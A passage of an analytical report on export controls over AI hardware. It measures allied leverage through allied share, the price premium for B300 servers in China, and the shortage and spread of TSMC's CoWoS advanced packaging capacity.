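A 1% rise in the input's price raises the cost of the product by θ per cent. Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make and contains $100 worth of some material, so θ is 0.01. If the maker uses the same amount, doubling the material's price raises the accelerator's cost by 1%, and a tenfold increase raises it by 9%. But if the maker can't get the material at all, it can't make the accelerator. Akimitsu concludes that the danger to users of such an input is being unable to get it, not having to pay more for it, and gives the example of gallium, a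 metal that comes almost entirely from China.

When a worldwide shortage raises the price of an input of this kind, accelerator makers pay a little more per unit and keep producing, whereas a complete export control stops the target's production however much the target is willing to pay. The difference is smaller when sellers make buyers wait instead of raising prices.

A control is also harder to enforce when the input is a small share of the product's cost. A manufacturer that can't make a $10,000 product without $100 worth of material can afford to pay a smuggler many times the normal price. When an input is a large share of an accelerator's cost, ordinary price increases hurt the buyer more, and the most the buyer can afford to pay is a smaller multiple of the normal price.

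### Why the usual concentration index misleads

Akimitsu's main project is to measure concentration throughout AI's supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The index is the sum of all suppliers' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000. US competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Stage | Largest suppliers | HHI |
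|---|---|---|
| **Chip design tools** | Three firms with 74% | 2,030 |
| **High-bandwidth memory** | SK Hynix with about 57% | 4,174 |
| **Advanced packaging** | TSMC with 90% | 8,100 |
| **Extreme ultraviolet lithography** | ASML with 100% | about 10,000 |

Leverage from export controls depends on which governments can regulate the suppliers, while the HHI measures only how concentrated a market is. Design tools are therefore not necessarily the weakest point of control, even though they have the lowest HHI. If three allied firms split a market equally, its HHI is 3,333. If ten do, it is 1,000, which would not worry a competition authority. In both cases, allied governments control 100% of supply. A market with a Chinese monopoly has an HHI of 10,000, but the allies would have no supply to withhold.

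The HHI can also stay the same while leverage falls sharply. If a Chinese firm replaces one of the three equal allied firms, the HHI remains 3,333 but the allied share falls to 67%. With σ at 2, the rise in the price index for a small target drops from infinite to threefold.

The allied share is a better measure. If s is each producer's share of world supply and r is the fraction of its output that the controlling governments can actually withhold, then

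allied share = the sum of s × r over all producers.

r is 1 for a fully regulated producer and 0 for one beyond the control's reach. Licences and smuggling put it in between. Design tools rank far higher by this measure than by HHI, because US firms supply almost all of them.

The allied share differs slightly from Clayton and colleagues' ω, which they calculate from the target's current spending. Current spending becomes misleading once a control is in force. If a ban on HBM worked perfectly, Chinese buyers would spend nothing on allied HBM, and ω would be zero just when the control was doing the most damage. For a target already under controls, it makes more sense to look at who could supply it if the controls did not exist.

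Measuring concentration by country gives a better picture of export control leverage than measuring it by firm. For frontier AI models, Akimitsu finds an HHI of around 500 when counting developers separately but about 5,500 when grouping them by country. But a country-level index still counts allies as separate competitors. Akimitsu's HBM figures imply that Samsung and Micron each have roughly a fifth of the market, which gives South Korea close to 80% and the United States the rest. The country-level HHI would be around 6,600 whether or not Seoul and Washington cooperated, even though their cooperation is what matters for an export control.

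Hirschman devised the index to measure how heavily a country's trade depended on a few partners, and its use for measuring competition between firms came later.

### The allies have to act together

If the United States could withhold only Micron's HBM, the allied share would be about 20%, and with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2, a small target's price index would rise by only a quarter. If South Korea's two producers also stopped selling, the target would have no allied HBM. Most of the leverage therefore comes from the allies withholding supply together, and the last member to join adds far more than its market share suggests.

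Clayton and colleagues estimate the power of the United States alone and of a coalition that also includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Alone, the United States could order its own banks to cut off a country. With its allies, it could also cut the country off from SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging system that banks use for international payments. The coalition supplies more than 80% or 90% of the foreign financial services that many countries buy. Clayton and colleagues calculate that adding Singapore, which is not a member, would considerably increase the coalition's power because so few alternatives would remain.

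Their estimates, which use 2019 trade data, also show why China is a difficult target. Among the countries they chart, China would lose least from a cut-off by either the United States or the coalition, because a large economy makes much of what it needs. But the estimates cover whole economies and group all goods and non-financial services together, so China can still depend on allied suppliers for one component even if it is hard to hurt overall.

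Allied firms also choose whether to comply with US restrictions. In the model, a firm such as SK Hynix or Tokyo Electron will comply if the Chinese business it gives up is worth less than its access to American technology and customers. Many firms seem to have made that calculation. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Western firms largely reported complying with US demands to reduce sales of certain technologies to China. Chinese firms responded to the chip controls by spending more on research and development.

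Complying with export controls costs a supplier more once a shortage ends, because other buyers no longer replace its lost Chinese sales. The end of a shortage can therefore strain an alliance even if every producer is still in an allied country, but China gains nothing from the shortage ending if the alliance holds.

Washington can also make cooperation harder by changing its policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how the Trump administration scrapped a worldwide system of chip restrictions in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on the H200, while Congress pushed for tighter controls. A Dutch or Japanese government that has asked its companies to give up sales to China will struggle to defend that request if the United States then sells China the finished chips.

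### Does dependence change how governments behave?

The models explain why dependence should give power, but they don't show that governments act on it. Liu and Yang looked for evidence of this in trade and diplomacy between 2001 and 2021. For each pair of countries, they calculated how much each depended on imports from the other and took the difference as a measure of power. They gave more weight to imports that were hard to replace, weighting each sector by 1/(σ − 1), the same term that appears as the exponent in Clayton and colleagues' expression.

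They then compared this measure with a news-based database of contacts between countries, such as requests for meetings, appeals for cooperation and negotiations. They looked at changes within each pair of countries over time and allowed for worldwide trends, the size of the two economies and how much they traded. When the imbalance in dependence rose by one standard deviation, diplomatic engagement the following year was 38.4% higher on average, or 18.8% higher at the median.

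Such a correlation could arise because diplomacy affects trade. To deal with this, Liu and Yang predicted each country's dependence from what it had imported in the late 1990s and from later changes in exporters' shares of the world market. For example, a country that bought a lot of machinery in the late 1990s would become more dependent on Germany if German machinery makers gained world market share, regardless of its relations with Germany. The predicted increases in dependence also led to more engagement.

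Several other results fit the theory. The effect was stronger in sectors whose products are hard to replace, and it was relatively strong for semiconductors. Depending on another country as a supplier mattered about twice as much as depending on it as a customer. The researchers found no clear effect among 15 long-standing members of the European Union, which have little scope to threaten one another's trade.

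Liu and Yang also studied close elections that brought a new party to power, which other countries could not easily have foreseen. When such an election worsened relations with another country, that country tended to gain power over the one that held the election, mainly by importing less from it. Governments apparently try to reduce their dependence before anyone exploits it.

The study is good evidence that governments respond to unequal dependence, but it doesn't show that the stronger side gets what it wants. Liu and Yang count contacts and cannot tell how a negotiation would have ended if the balance had been different. Their formula relies on an approximation that works for small import shares, so it misses the steep rise in power near full control. Their data also don't measure shortage.

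Measures for whole economies can disagree about which country is stronger. By Liu and Yang's measure, which covers only goods, China had power over the United States for most of the period. Bhattathiripad and Veetil, who include services and compare losses with the size of each economy, find the United States stronger than all 79 of its partners. For judging a control on one component, the allied share and the available substitutes are far more informative than either result.

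### Does hardware matter as much as the controls assume?

Controlling the supply of chips would give less leverage if AI developers could do without them. Chatham House argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Smugglers reportedly move them through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers can improve their models with more efficient algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. Countries benefit from AI by using it throughout the economy, which often takes only small models.

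Smuggling weakens export controls by lowering r in the formula for the allied share, but how much gets through matters more than whether any does. If 5% of the supply of a fully controlled input leaks out, that may meet all of a small country's needs, but it won't meet China's if China wants 20% of world supply.

The argument from efficiency is less convincing. DeepSeek's success shows that a good laboratory can do a lot with limited hardware, but we don't know what it could have done with more. Better algorithms also help developers who have plenty of chips. If a new method doubles what each chip can do, a company with 100,000 chips still has ten times the computing power of a company with 10,000. Efficiency closes the gap only if rivals can't copy the method, or if extra computing power stops being useful.

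Wide use of AI still requires hardware, because even small models, which need less computing power per user, must serve many users across an economy. Chatham House accepts that export controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. Among other measures, it recommends limits based on computing power and checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud. Both are easier to enforce if governments know where the chips are.

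Even so, Chatham House is right that losing chips is not the same as losing AI capability. Allied control can largely determine how many advanced chips a Chinese developer gets, but the effect on its models depends on how easily it can substitute other inputs for chips, including algorithms, data and engineers' time. This elasticity is separate from σ, which describes how easily a buyer can replace one supplier's chips with another's, and Clayton and colleagues do not estimate it.

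## How to tell a shortage from a control in prices and capacity

The allied share and the elasticity of substitution are hard to measure for an input that people trade illegally. Prices, delivery times and factory output are easier to observe, and a shortage affects them differently than an export control does.

During a worldwide shortage, all buyers pay more or wait longer, and the factories that make the input run at full capacity. Under a binding control, the target pays more than other buyers for the same product or can't get it at all, even if factories abroad have spare capacity. Idle factories in the target country can also be a sign of a control. If Chinese packaging plants ran at half capacity for lack of memory while plants elsewhere received all the memory they ordered, a worldwide shortage could not explain the difference.

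### Splitting a price into three parts

The price that a target pays for an input is the sum of three amounts:

target's price = normal price + shortage premium + control premium.

The normal price is what buyers would pay if supply were ample. The shortage premium is how much more than the normal price unrestricted buyers currently pay. The control premium, or price gap, is the difference between what the target pays and what unrestricted buyers pay for the same thing. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of dollars per accelerator.

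| Situation | Normal price | Shortage premium | Control premium | Target pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortage, no control** | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| **Shortage and control** | 30 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| **Control, after allied producers end the shortage** | 30 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| **Control, after outside producers end the shortage** | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

In the third row, a fixed number of accelerators still gets past the control. Their price depends on what buyers in the target country will pay for that number, so a lower price abroad does not change it. The control premium therefore rises by $10,000, even though the control has not changed. If resellers would instead supply any number of accelerators for $60,000 more than they pay abroad, the target's price would fall to $90,000. In the last row, outside producers can meet all the target's demand with equally good products, so the control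 premium disappears.

The method needs a price at which unrestricted buyers can get the product. When a manufacturer makes customers queue instead of raising its price, the list price is lower than that. Suppose the list price is $35,000 and a buyer who won't wait pays a reseller $40,000. Anyone who used the list price would mistake $5,000 of the shortage premium for an effect of the control.

The control premium is also slightly larger than what the target would save if the control ended, because a ban in a tight market lowers the price for everyone else. If the target's return to the market would raise the world price from $40,000 to $45,000, ending the control would save the target $55,000 per accelerator, not $60,000.

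Interpreting prices also requires data on quantities, because a control premium can rise either when fewer chips reach the target or when its AI companies want more of them. A perfectly enforced ban would produce no observable premium, since there would be no sales.

### The price of a B300 server in China

US rules bar Nvidia from selling its B300 accelerator to China, but traders there still offer it, usually in servers that hold eight. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that these servers were priced at up to $3.4 million in late November 2026, five to six times the US price, after rising steeply since the spring.

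| Date in 2026 | Reported price of a B300 server in China |
|---|---|
| **April** | $0.8 million to $1.0 million |
| **June** | more than $1.1 million |
| **September** | more than $2.2 million |
| **October 10** | about $2.5 million or more |
| **November 9** | $2.8 million |
| **November 26** | up to $3.4 million |

The figures for April, September and October come from traders who spoke to the Chinese magazine Caijing for *倒卖B300* ("Reselling B300s", 2026). The June figure is from James (2026), *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, and the November 9 figure is from Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Prices up to October are converted from yuan at about 6.8 to the dollar.

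Ferreira's markup implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000. Caijing gives a factory price of about $550,000. Taking $550,000 as the normal price and $620,000 as the price to unrestricted buyers, the $3.4 million splits into

$550,000 + $70,000 + $2,780,000.

The control premium is then about 82% of the total.

The estimate of the shortage premium is probably too low, because rents suggest that a B300 server is worth more than its $620,000 price outside China. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied rent of $10.85 an hour for each B300 on November 28. A server rented out around the clock at that rate would earn about $760,000 in a year. Either the index overstates what customers pay, or servers are so scarce that their official price is a poor guide to their value. But even if an American buyer had to pay $1 million for immediate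 delivery, the control premium would still be $2.4 million, or 71% of the Chinese price.

The direction of prices is stronger evidence than any one split, because a worldwide shortage can't make the same product cheaper outside a country and more expensive inside it. B300 rents fell by 5.7% in the week to November 28, while the price of a server in China was reaching its highest reported level. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) describes data centres in Asia trying to find American customers for their capacity. Sellers were also offering thousands of B300s intended for data centres serving Chinese companies, according to CNBC's sources in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026).

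B300 rents probably fell because a US rule had just forced one group of owners to look for new customers at the same time, not because the worldwide shortage had ended. Rents for Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 all rose in the same week, and Nvidia said on November 17 that demand still far exceeded supply.

### Other explanations for the gap

Some of the reported price gap may not be real. Caijing describes a market full of middlemen, false offers and forged bank records. One trader spent nearly two months looking for B300s without completing a sale. When he went to a hotel to meet a supposed owner, he found 40 or 50 other people waiting, and everyone he asked was also a middleman. In a market like this, most quoted prices are asking prices, and "up to $3.4 million" is the top of the range. But even at half that price, buyers in China would be paying nearly three times as much as Americans.

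Other products also became much more expensive in China, so false B300 offers are unlikely to be the only explanation for the high prices. James reports that the price of servers with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, had tripled to as much as $82,000 by June. A workstation card popular with AI startups rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. TechSpot also notes that Nvidia refuses to service diverted B300 systems. Chinese buyers are therefore paying more for a worse product, and the price gap for identical goods would be larger.

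Enforcement risk accounts for part of the increase. Industry sources told Reuters in April that strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling had nearly doubled the price, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026). The Next Web (2026) attributes the fall in supply to a US prosecution that frightened off brokers and logistics companies. Enforcement risk is better seen as part of the control than as a separate explanation, because a ban needs enforcement to have a practical effect. The premium therefore depends on how likely traders think they are to get caught, and it could fall quickly if prosecutions stopped.

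The remote-access rule of November 19, 2026 came too late to explain most of the increase. The price rose by about $2.4 million between April and late November, and roughly three quarters of that came by November 9, a week before the Commerce Department announced the rule. But Nvidia had already begun to restrict rentals. Downing reports a quota that required its overseas partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese.

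The rule probably widened the gap from both sides. Chinese companies that could no longer rent B300s abroad had more reason to buy them at home, while the data centres that had served them needed new customers. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, reports that some suppliers now refuse to sell to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, if any of the capacity will go to Chinese firms. These refusals help keep the surplus abroad from lowering computing costs for Chinese customers.

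The effect of China's own import policy on prices is harder to separate from that of the US controls. James links the June price rises partly to a Chinese customs freeze on chips that the United States allowed Nvidia to sell. Fadilpasic (2026) reports in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* that China had begun to admit small shipments by September. Most of the H200s Nvidia had made for China were still in Hong Kong in November. The H200 is less powerful than the B300 but can do much of the same work, so Beijing's restrictions on it probably raised the price of the B300 too.

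Comparing H200 prices inside and outside China would be one way to estimate the effect of Chinese policy. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that the US government takes 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China. If Nvidia passed on the whole charge, an H200 would cost a third more in China than elsewhere. Any further gap would come mostly from Chinese import limits, if Nvidia had not reached the US cap on volume. The result would not apply exactly to the B300, but it would show whether Beijing's contribution to the gap was large.

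Chinese buyers paid a premium before any of these events. In July 2025, DIGITIMES reported a markup of about 50% in China on servers with eight B200s. The US ban already applied then, so most of the later increase must come from tighter enforcement, fewer alternatives and growing demand rather than the ban.

### Foreign availability in US export law

US law has a test for whether other suppliers undermine a control. Part 768 of the export regulations sets out the procedure, which originated in the Export Administration Act of 1979 and applies to national security controls. An item has "foreign availability" if the target can in fact obtain it from a non-US source, in quality comparable to the American item and in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. Officials judge quality by features such as performance, ease of maintenance and service life.

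A company can submit evidence and ask for an assessment, or BIS can start one itself. If BIS finds foreign availability, the government would normally lift the control or approve the licence. The president can keep the control for national security reasons, but the government must then try to turn outside supply into allied supply by persuading the supplying country to stop the sales.

The statement of policy in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 likewise says that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources "generally are less effective".

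Foreign availability is close to outside supply, and is a better measure than American market share. A South Korean product is foreign, but it isn't available to China if the South Korean government refuses to license it. The condition on quantity also makes sense, because a laboratory that makes a few excellent chips a month can't replace Nvidia.

The condition on quantity means that a finding can change with the market, since outside producers with full order books may have idle capacity once a shortage ends. To judge how long a control will work, an official should therefore ask what outside producers could supply after the shortage, as well as what they can supply now.

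The definition also omits price. An input that the target can buy abroad at three times the normal price may count as available, even though the control is raising the target's costs.

### Supply-risk scores for minerals

Governments that worry about losing access to minerals have developed more elaborate measures. The European Commission scores raw materials with a formula that the EU wrote into its Critical Raw Materials Act in 2024:

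supply risk = [G × IR/2 + E × (1 − IR/2)] × (1 − R) × SI.

G measures how concentrated world production is by country, and E does the same for the countries that supply the EU. Both are versions of the HHI that give extra weight to poorly governed countries and adjust for export restrictions and trade agreements. IR is import reliance, from 0 to 1. R is the share of demand that recycled material meets. SI is a substitution index that is close to 1 when substitutes are poor and lower when they are good.

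Suppose a hypothetical material that the EU imports entirely has G at 4, E at 2 and recycling at 10%. If SI is 0.9, the score is 3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 2.4. If much better substitutes lower SI to 0.5, the score falls to about 1.4. Both scores are above the EU's supply-risk threshold of 1 for critical materials, which must also pass a separate test of economic importance.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) used a different score for the American list of critical minerals in 2022. The score was the cube root of the product of three quantities: the chance that foreign supply would be disrupted, American dependence on imports, and the vulnerability of the industries that use the mineral. The chance of disruption depended on how concentrated production was and on each producing country's ability and willingness to supply the United States. The score had no separate term for substitutes.

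For the 2025 list, the USGS replaced this score with estimates of economic damage. It modelled more than 1,200 trade disruptions affecting 84 minerals, calculated how much each would reduce US output, and weighted the losses by their probability. The model accounts for substitution through how buyers respond to higher prices. This approach comes closer to measuring leverage, because it estimates a loss instead of assuming that concentration causes one.

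Neither system is meant to measure shortage. The EU formula uses averages over several years and has no term for order backlogs, stocks or idle capacity, so a mineral can be plentiful and still score highly. That is an advantage when judging an export control. Comparing prices inside and outside the producing country then shows whether a restriction is binding.

The governance weights are a bigger problem. They make sense for a European buyer worried about coups or corruption, but they would mislead a Chinese official applying the same formula to HBM. South Korea and the United States are relatively well governed, which would lower the score, but good government also makes them better at enforcing a ban. For export controls, the right weight for each supplying country is the fraction of its output that it can and will withhold from the target. The American "willingness" term is closer to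 this, but it measures willingness to supply the United States, so a version for China would need different numbers.

### Dallas's objection

All of these tests concern who can supply a particular input or what can replace it. Mark Dallas of Union College argues in *Rethinking Export Controls* (2024) that this focus on inputs makes American leverage look stronger than it is. He points out that a government usually cares about what its rival does with a particular chip rather than whether the rival has it, and there may be another way to do the same thing. He calls inputs that look indispensable but aren't "mirage" chokepoints.

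A target can redesign its product. Some analysts have suggested that Huawei could build its 5G base stations with older and simpler chips by changing the software and the system around them. During the car industry's chip shortage, Tesla rewrote its software within weeks to use chips that were easier to find. A target can also reach its goal in another way. Dallas noted that Chinese companies could train AI models in data centres abroad without importing restricted chips. Targets can also switch to open-source technology or move engineers into industries that the controls don't cover.

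Dallas supports the argument by comparing two Chinese companies. US firms had similarly dominant shares of the markets for the design software Huawei needed and for some of the machines used by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Yet after the controls, Huawei's annual revenue fell by 29% in 2021, while SMIC's quarterly revenue more than doubled between late 2019 and late 2022. A supplier can withdraw a software licence immediately, but SMIC could keep using the machines it had already installed.

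SMIC's revenue is weak evidence for the difference between software and installed machines, although the difference is real. Its revenue doubled over three years that included a severe worldwide chip shortage, when almost any factory could sell all it made at higher prices. UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that faced no such export controls, also doubled its revenue in those years. Dallas attributes SMIC's growth to Chinese customers who had lost their foreign suppliers, and the rising Chinese share of its sales fits that explanation, but part of the growth must have come from the shortage.

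Dallas's point about data centres abroad has held up better. The United States wrote a rule against renting capacity in them, which would have been unnecessary if controlling shipments to China had been enough. But the rule also shows a limit of his objection, because an alternative route helps the target only if the controlling government can't close it, and the United States could still control data centres full of Nvidia chips. Dallas accepts that some chokepoints are genuine, such as Google's Android operating system, which remained on most Chinese phones long after China had blocked nearly all of Google's other products.

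Market shares can't settle which chokepoints are genuine. The missing measurement is how much more it costs the target to reach the same end without the input:

replacement ratio = cost by the best alternative route ÷ cost with the controlled input.

Suppose a Chinese company could train a model for $100 million with B300s. With a larger number of Huawei chips, rewritten software and three extra months, it could train an equally good one for $130 million, so the replacement ratio is 1.3. Even with an allied share of 100%, the control can add no more than $30 million and three months to the company's training run. If the alternative cost $500 million, the same allied share would give much more leverage.

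The replacement ratio has to apply at the scale that matters. Huawei can make only so many chips, so one company might manage with them while the whole Chinese industry could not. The ratio should also include delay, and researchers would need to update it as software improves. They could estimate it by running the same training or customer-service workload on both kinds of hardware and recording the cost, the time and the engineering work required. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted by China Money Network, says Nvidia chips make top-level AI work faster and easier but are "no longer the only path". The ratio would measure how large that advantage is.

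Until someone makes such measurements, the B300 price is a rough substitute. A company that pays five times the American price for a server presumably has no cheaper way to do the same work. If servers would make up half of a project's cost at American prices, paying five times as much for them triples the total, and the buyer evidently prefers that to its alternatives. But this evidence covers only the companies that still buy B300s, and Dallas's argument is mainly about those that have already found a good alternative and left the market.

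## Advanced packaging: a shortage that eased

In 2023 packaging limited the world's output of AI accelerators, and TSMC expected to relieve the shortage by early 2025. It has since increased its CoWoS capacity several times over, yet in late 2026 customers still want more than it can supply. China's accelerator output depends on how much Chinese companies can package themselves and how many processors and memory stacks they have available, and hardly at all on when TSMC catches up with demand.

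### Capacity and demand since 2023

In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and called the shortage temporary. Shilov reports that Liu expected expansion to relieve it in a year and a half, or around March 2025.

TSMC's statements about the expansion mostly give growth rates, not quantities. *CoWoS Capacity Shortage Challenges AI Chip Demand* (2024), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, describes a July 2023 plan to double capacity, which TSMC thought might balance supply and demand by the end of 2024. *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) reports a larger plan from May 2024, to more than quadruple the 2023 level in three years. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports that in May 2026 TSMC forecast average growth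 of more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027. At 80% a year, capacity would grow about nineteenfold over those five years.

The capacity figures come from investors and suppliers, who count the silicon wafers that CoWoS lines can process each month. TrendForce cites an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 for TSMC in 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 by the end of 2026 and a planned 260,000 by 2028. The figure in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) comes from market talk.

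These estimates fit TSMC's growth rates fairly well. Working backwards from 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 at 80% a year gives about 111,000 in 2026, 62,000 in 2025, 34,000 in 2024 and 19,000 in 2023. Actual growth was surely less steady, but a roughly sixfold increase between 2023 and 2026 is plausible. TSMC therefore seems to have added more capacity than it planned in 2024, but Liu's forecast failed because demand grew too.

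Epoch AI judged that the shortage eased during 2025, but on TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that October, chief executive C.C. Wei described both chip fabrication and packaging capacity as very tight. The two accounts are compatible if "eased" means that packaging was no longer the tightest stage. On TSMC's January 2026 call, management named the supply of processor wafers as the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's summary, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. An analyst on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) said in April that customers were reporting the same thing.

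Any easing of the packaging shortage was brief. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) stated in April that CoWoS had been in short supply since 2023 and forecast only slight relief by 2027. In June, investors put the gap between supply and demand at about 20% and expected it to shrink to 10% by the end of the year. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Chen still found a shortage in September. The latest report, from October 27, is Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, but TSMC had not confirmed it. The shortage may well be shrinking, but nothing published by early December 2026 indicates that it is over.

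The investors' 20% gap in June 2026 is the same size as the one Liu described in 2023. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because they come from different people and customers' orders are a poor measure of demand. Wei told analysts in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth".

Bigger accelerators have also absorbed much of the new capacity. Engineers measure an interposer, the slice of silicon under the processor and memory, in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography scanner can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. A standard wafer has room for at most 41 two-reticle interposers or 16 five-reticle ones, and fewer in practice because rectangles don't fill a circle. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会* ("TSMC earnings call"), reports that TSMC now mass-produces five-reticle packages and is developing nine- and fourteen-reticle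 versions. If every package grew from two reticles to five, six times as many wafers would yield only about 2.4 times as many accelerators, although each would be more powerful.

### Why packaging lines can grow faster than fabs

Making a CoWoS package starts in a chip factory but doesn't need the newest machines. TrendForce describes a 65-nanometre process, several generations behind those used for AI processors. Machines make vertical connections through a silicon layer called an interposer and mount the processor and memory on it. The assembly then goes onto a larger base called a substrate. Interposer production was the bottleneck in early 2024. The investment bank J.P. Morgan blamed long waits for the high-precision tools that make the vertical connections, and downtime for cleaning and inspecting existing tools.

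In mid-2026, packaging tools took at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen. TSMC needs two to three years to build a new processor fab and another one to two years to bring it to full production. A company with a suitable building can therefore get a new packaging line running much sooner than a new fab.

Packaging loses much of its advantage when it needs a new building. In July 2023 TSMC announced a packaging plant in Tongluo, Taiwan, costing about $2.9 billion, with mass production scheduled for mid-2027, well after Liu's date for the end of the shortage. Most of the early relief had to come from existing space. In 2024, for example, TSMC bought a disused display factory in Tainan from the panel maker Innolux and began converting it.

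Packaging is also cheaper to expand. TSMC budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for capital spending in 2026, with 70% to 80% allotted to advanced chip fabrication and 10% to 20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other items together.

Specialist packaging companies were slow to help. Analysts whom Shilov cited in 2023 said that a packaging company loses one chip if it makes a mistake on an ordinary processor, while a mistake on a package with four processor chips and eight memory stacks can cost it hundreds or thousands of dollars. Margins on the work were too thin to justify that risk and the investment in new lines.

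Three years of shortage evidently improved the terms. By June 2026, investors expected TSMC's partners to add their own capacity of 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. According to TrendForce, the overflow benefits SPIL, a Taiwanese subsidiary of ASE, and Amkor, an American company. UMC, another Taiwanese chipmaker, supplies interposers that packaging companies can assemble. Customers are also considering Intel's EMIB, which connects chips through small silicon bridges set into the substrate instead of a full interposer.

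Wei welcomed EMIB, even though it competes with TSMC's dominant packaging business. Packaging brought in only a little over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to StatementDog, and the packaging shortage was holding back sales of the processors that bring in most of the rest. TSMC therefore gains when another company packages a processor that TSMC would otherwise have sold later or not at all.

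### Who controls the stage

The significance of Akimitsu's 90% figure for TSMC's market share depends on what counts as advanced packaging. CoWoS is TSMC's own process, so TSMC has all of that market by definition. Its share is considerably lower if comparable lines at other companies are counted.

| What counts as the market | Largest supplier | Do Chinese companies take part? |
|---|---|---|
| **CoWoS by name** | TSMC, 100% | No |
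| **CoWoS-type capacity of TSMC and its partners, 2026** | TSMC, 67% to 74% | Not in this count |
| **All outsourced assembly and testing, early 2024** | ASE, about 32% | Yes, several large ones |

The range in the second row comes from dividing the investors' estimates for TSMC by the total for TSMC and its partners. ASE's share is TrendForce's figure for the market of specialist packaging and testing companies, which excludes TSMC.

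As packaging work spreads from TSMC to ASE, Amkor and Intel, the HHI falls but the allied share barely changes, because Taiwanese and American companies own almost all of the new capacity. TSMC's latest $100 billion investment in Arizona includes packaging plants, whose output would be under US jurisdiction without relying on the foreign direct product rule.

None of the three shares measures what packaging a Chinese accelerator designer could buy in China. The counts that make TSMC look dominant leave out most Chinese packaging for Chinese customers, so a 90% share for TSMC is weak evidence of how much harm a ban would do.

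### What Chinese packaging companies can do

SJ Semiconductor, in Jiangyin, is the nearest Chinese equivalent to TSMC's packaging business. The chipmaker SMIC and the packaging company JCET founded it in 2014. It specialises in 2.5D packaging, which places chips side by side on an interposer, and claims in its listing prospectus to have earned about 85% of mainland China's revenue from that work in 2024. The United States put it on the Entity List in December 2020, and it has grown even though its American suppliers have since needed licences to sell to it.

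JCET, one of the world's largest packaging companies, announced in January 2023 that it was mass-producing multi-chip packages with a process called XDFOI. Tongfu Microelectronics gained much of its packaging expertise from AMD. It bought control of AMD's plants in Suzhou and Penang in 2016 and still packages AMD processors.

These facts show that China has the basic skills, but not how well any of the three can package large accelerators with HBM in volume. A processor without stacked memory is much easier to package. TSMC told investors in October 2026 that it believed no other company was mass-producing five-reticle packages.

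A packaging industry far too small for Nvidia could be big enough for Huawei, which doesn't need to match TSMC's largest packages or its volume. If a wafer yields 15 accelerator packages, a million accelerators a year would take about 5,600 wafers a month, or 4% of TSMC's estimated capacity at the end of 2026. The interposers could be made on a 65-nanometre process, which Chinese fabs have used for many years.

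Quality is a more likely problem than capacity. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in March 2025 that, according to his industry sources, about 75% of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators were surviving packaging. TSMC's figure for CoWoS is above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). Huawei has had time to improve since Allen wrote, and the two companies may count failures differently.

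A low survival rate in packaging reduces output even when packaging lines have spare capacity, because a failed package usually wastes the memory inside it. If Huawei had enough HBM for 300,000 accelerators and 75% survived packaging, it would have 225,000. At 98% it would have 294,000, almost a third more, from the same memory. Packaging failures can therefore limit Huawei's output even when another stage is the bottleneck. Huawei can raise its survival rate through practice and better process control, but more packaging plants in Taiwan don't help it with either.

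The available evidence suggests that HBM and processor fabrication limit Huawei more than packaging capacity does. Testing this directly would require figures on how heavily Chinese companies use their 2.5D packaging lines. If SJ Semiconductor had a long queue of finished processors with memory ready to attach, packaging would be the limit.

### Packaging companies as witnesses

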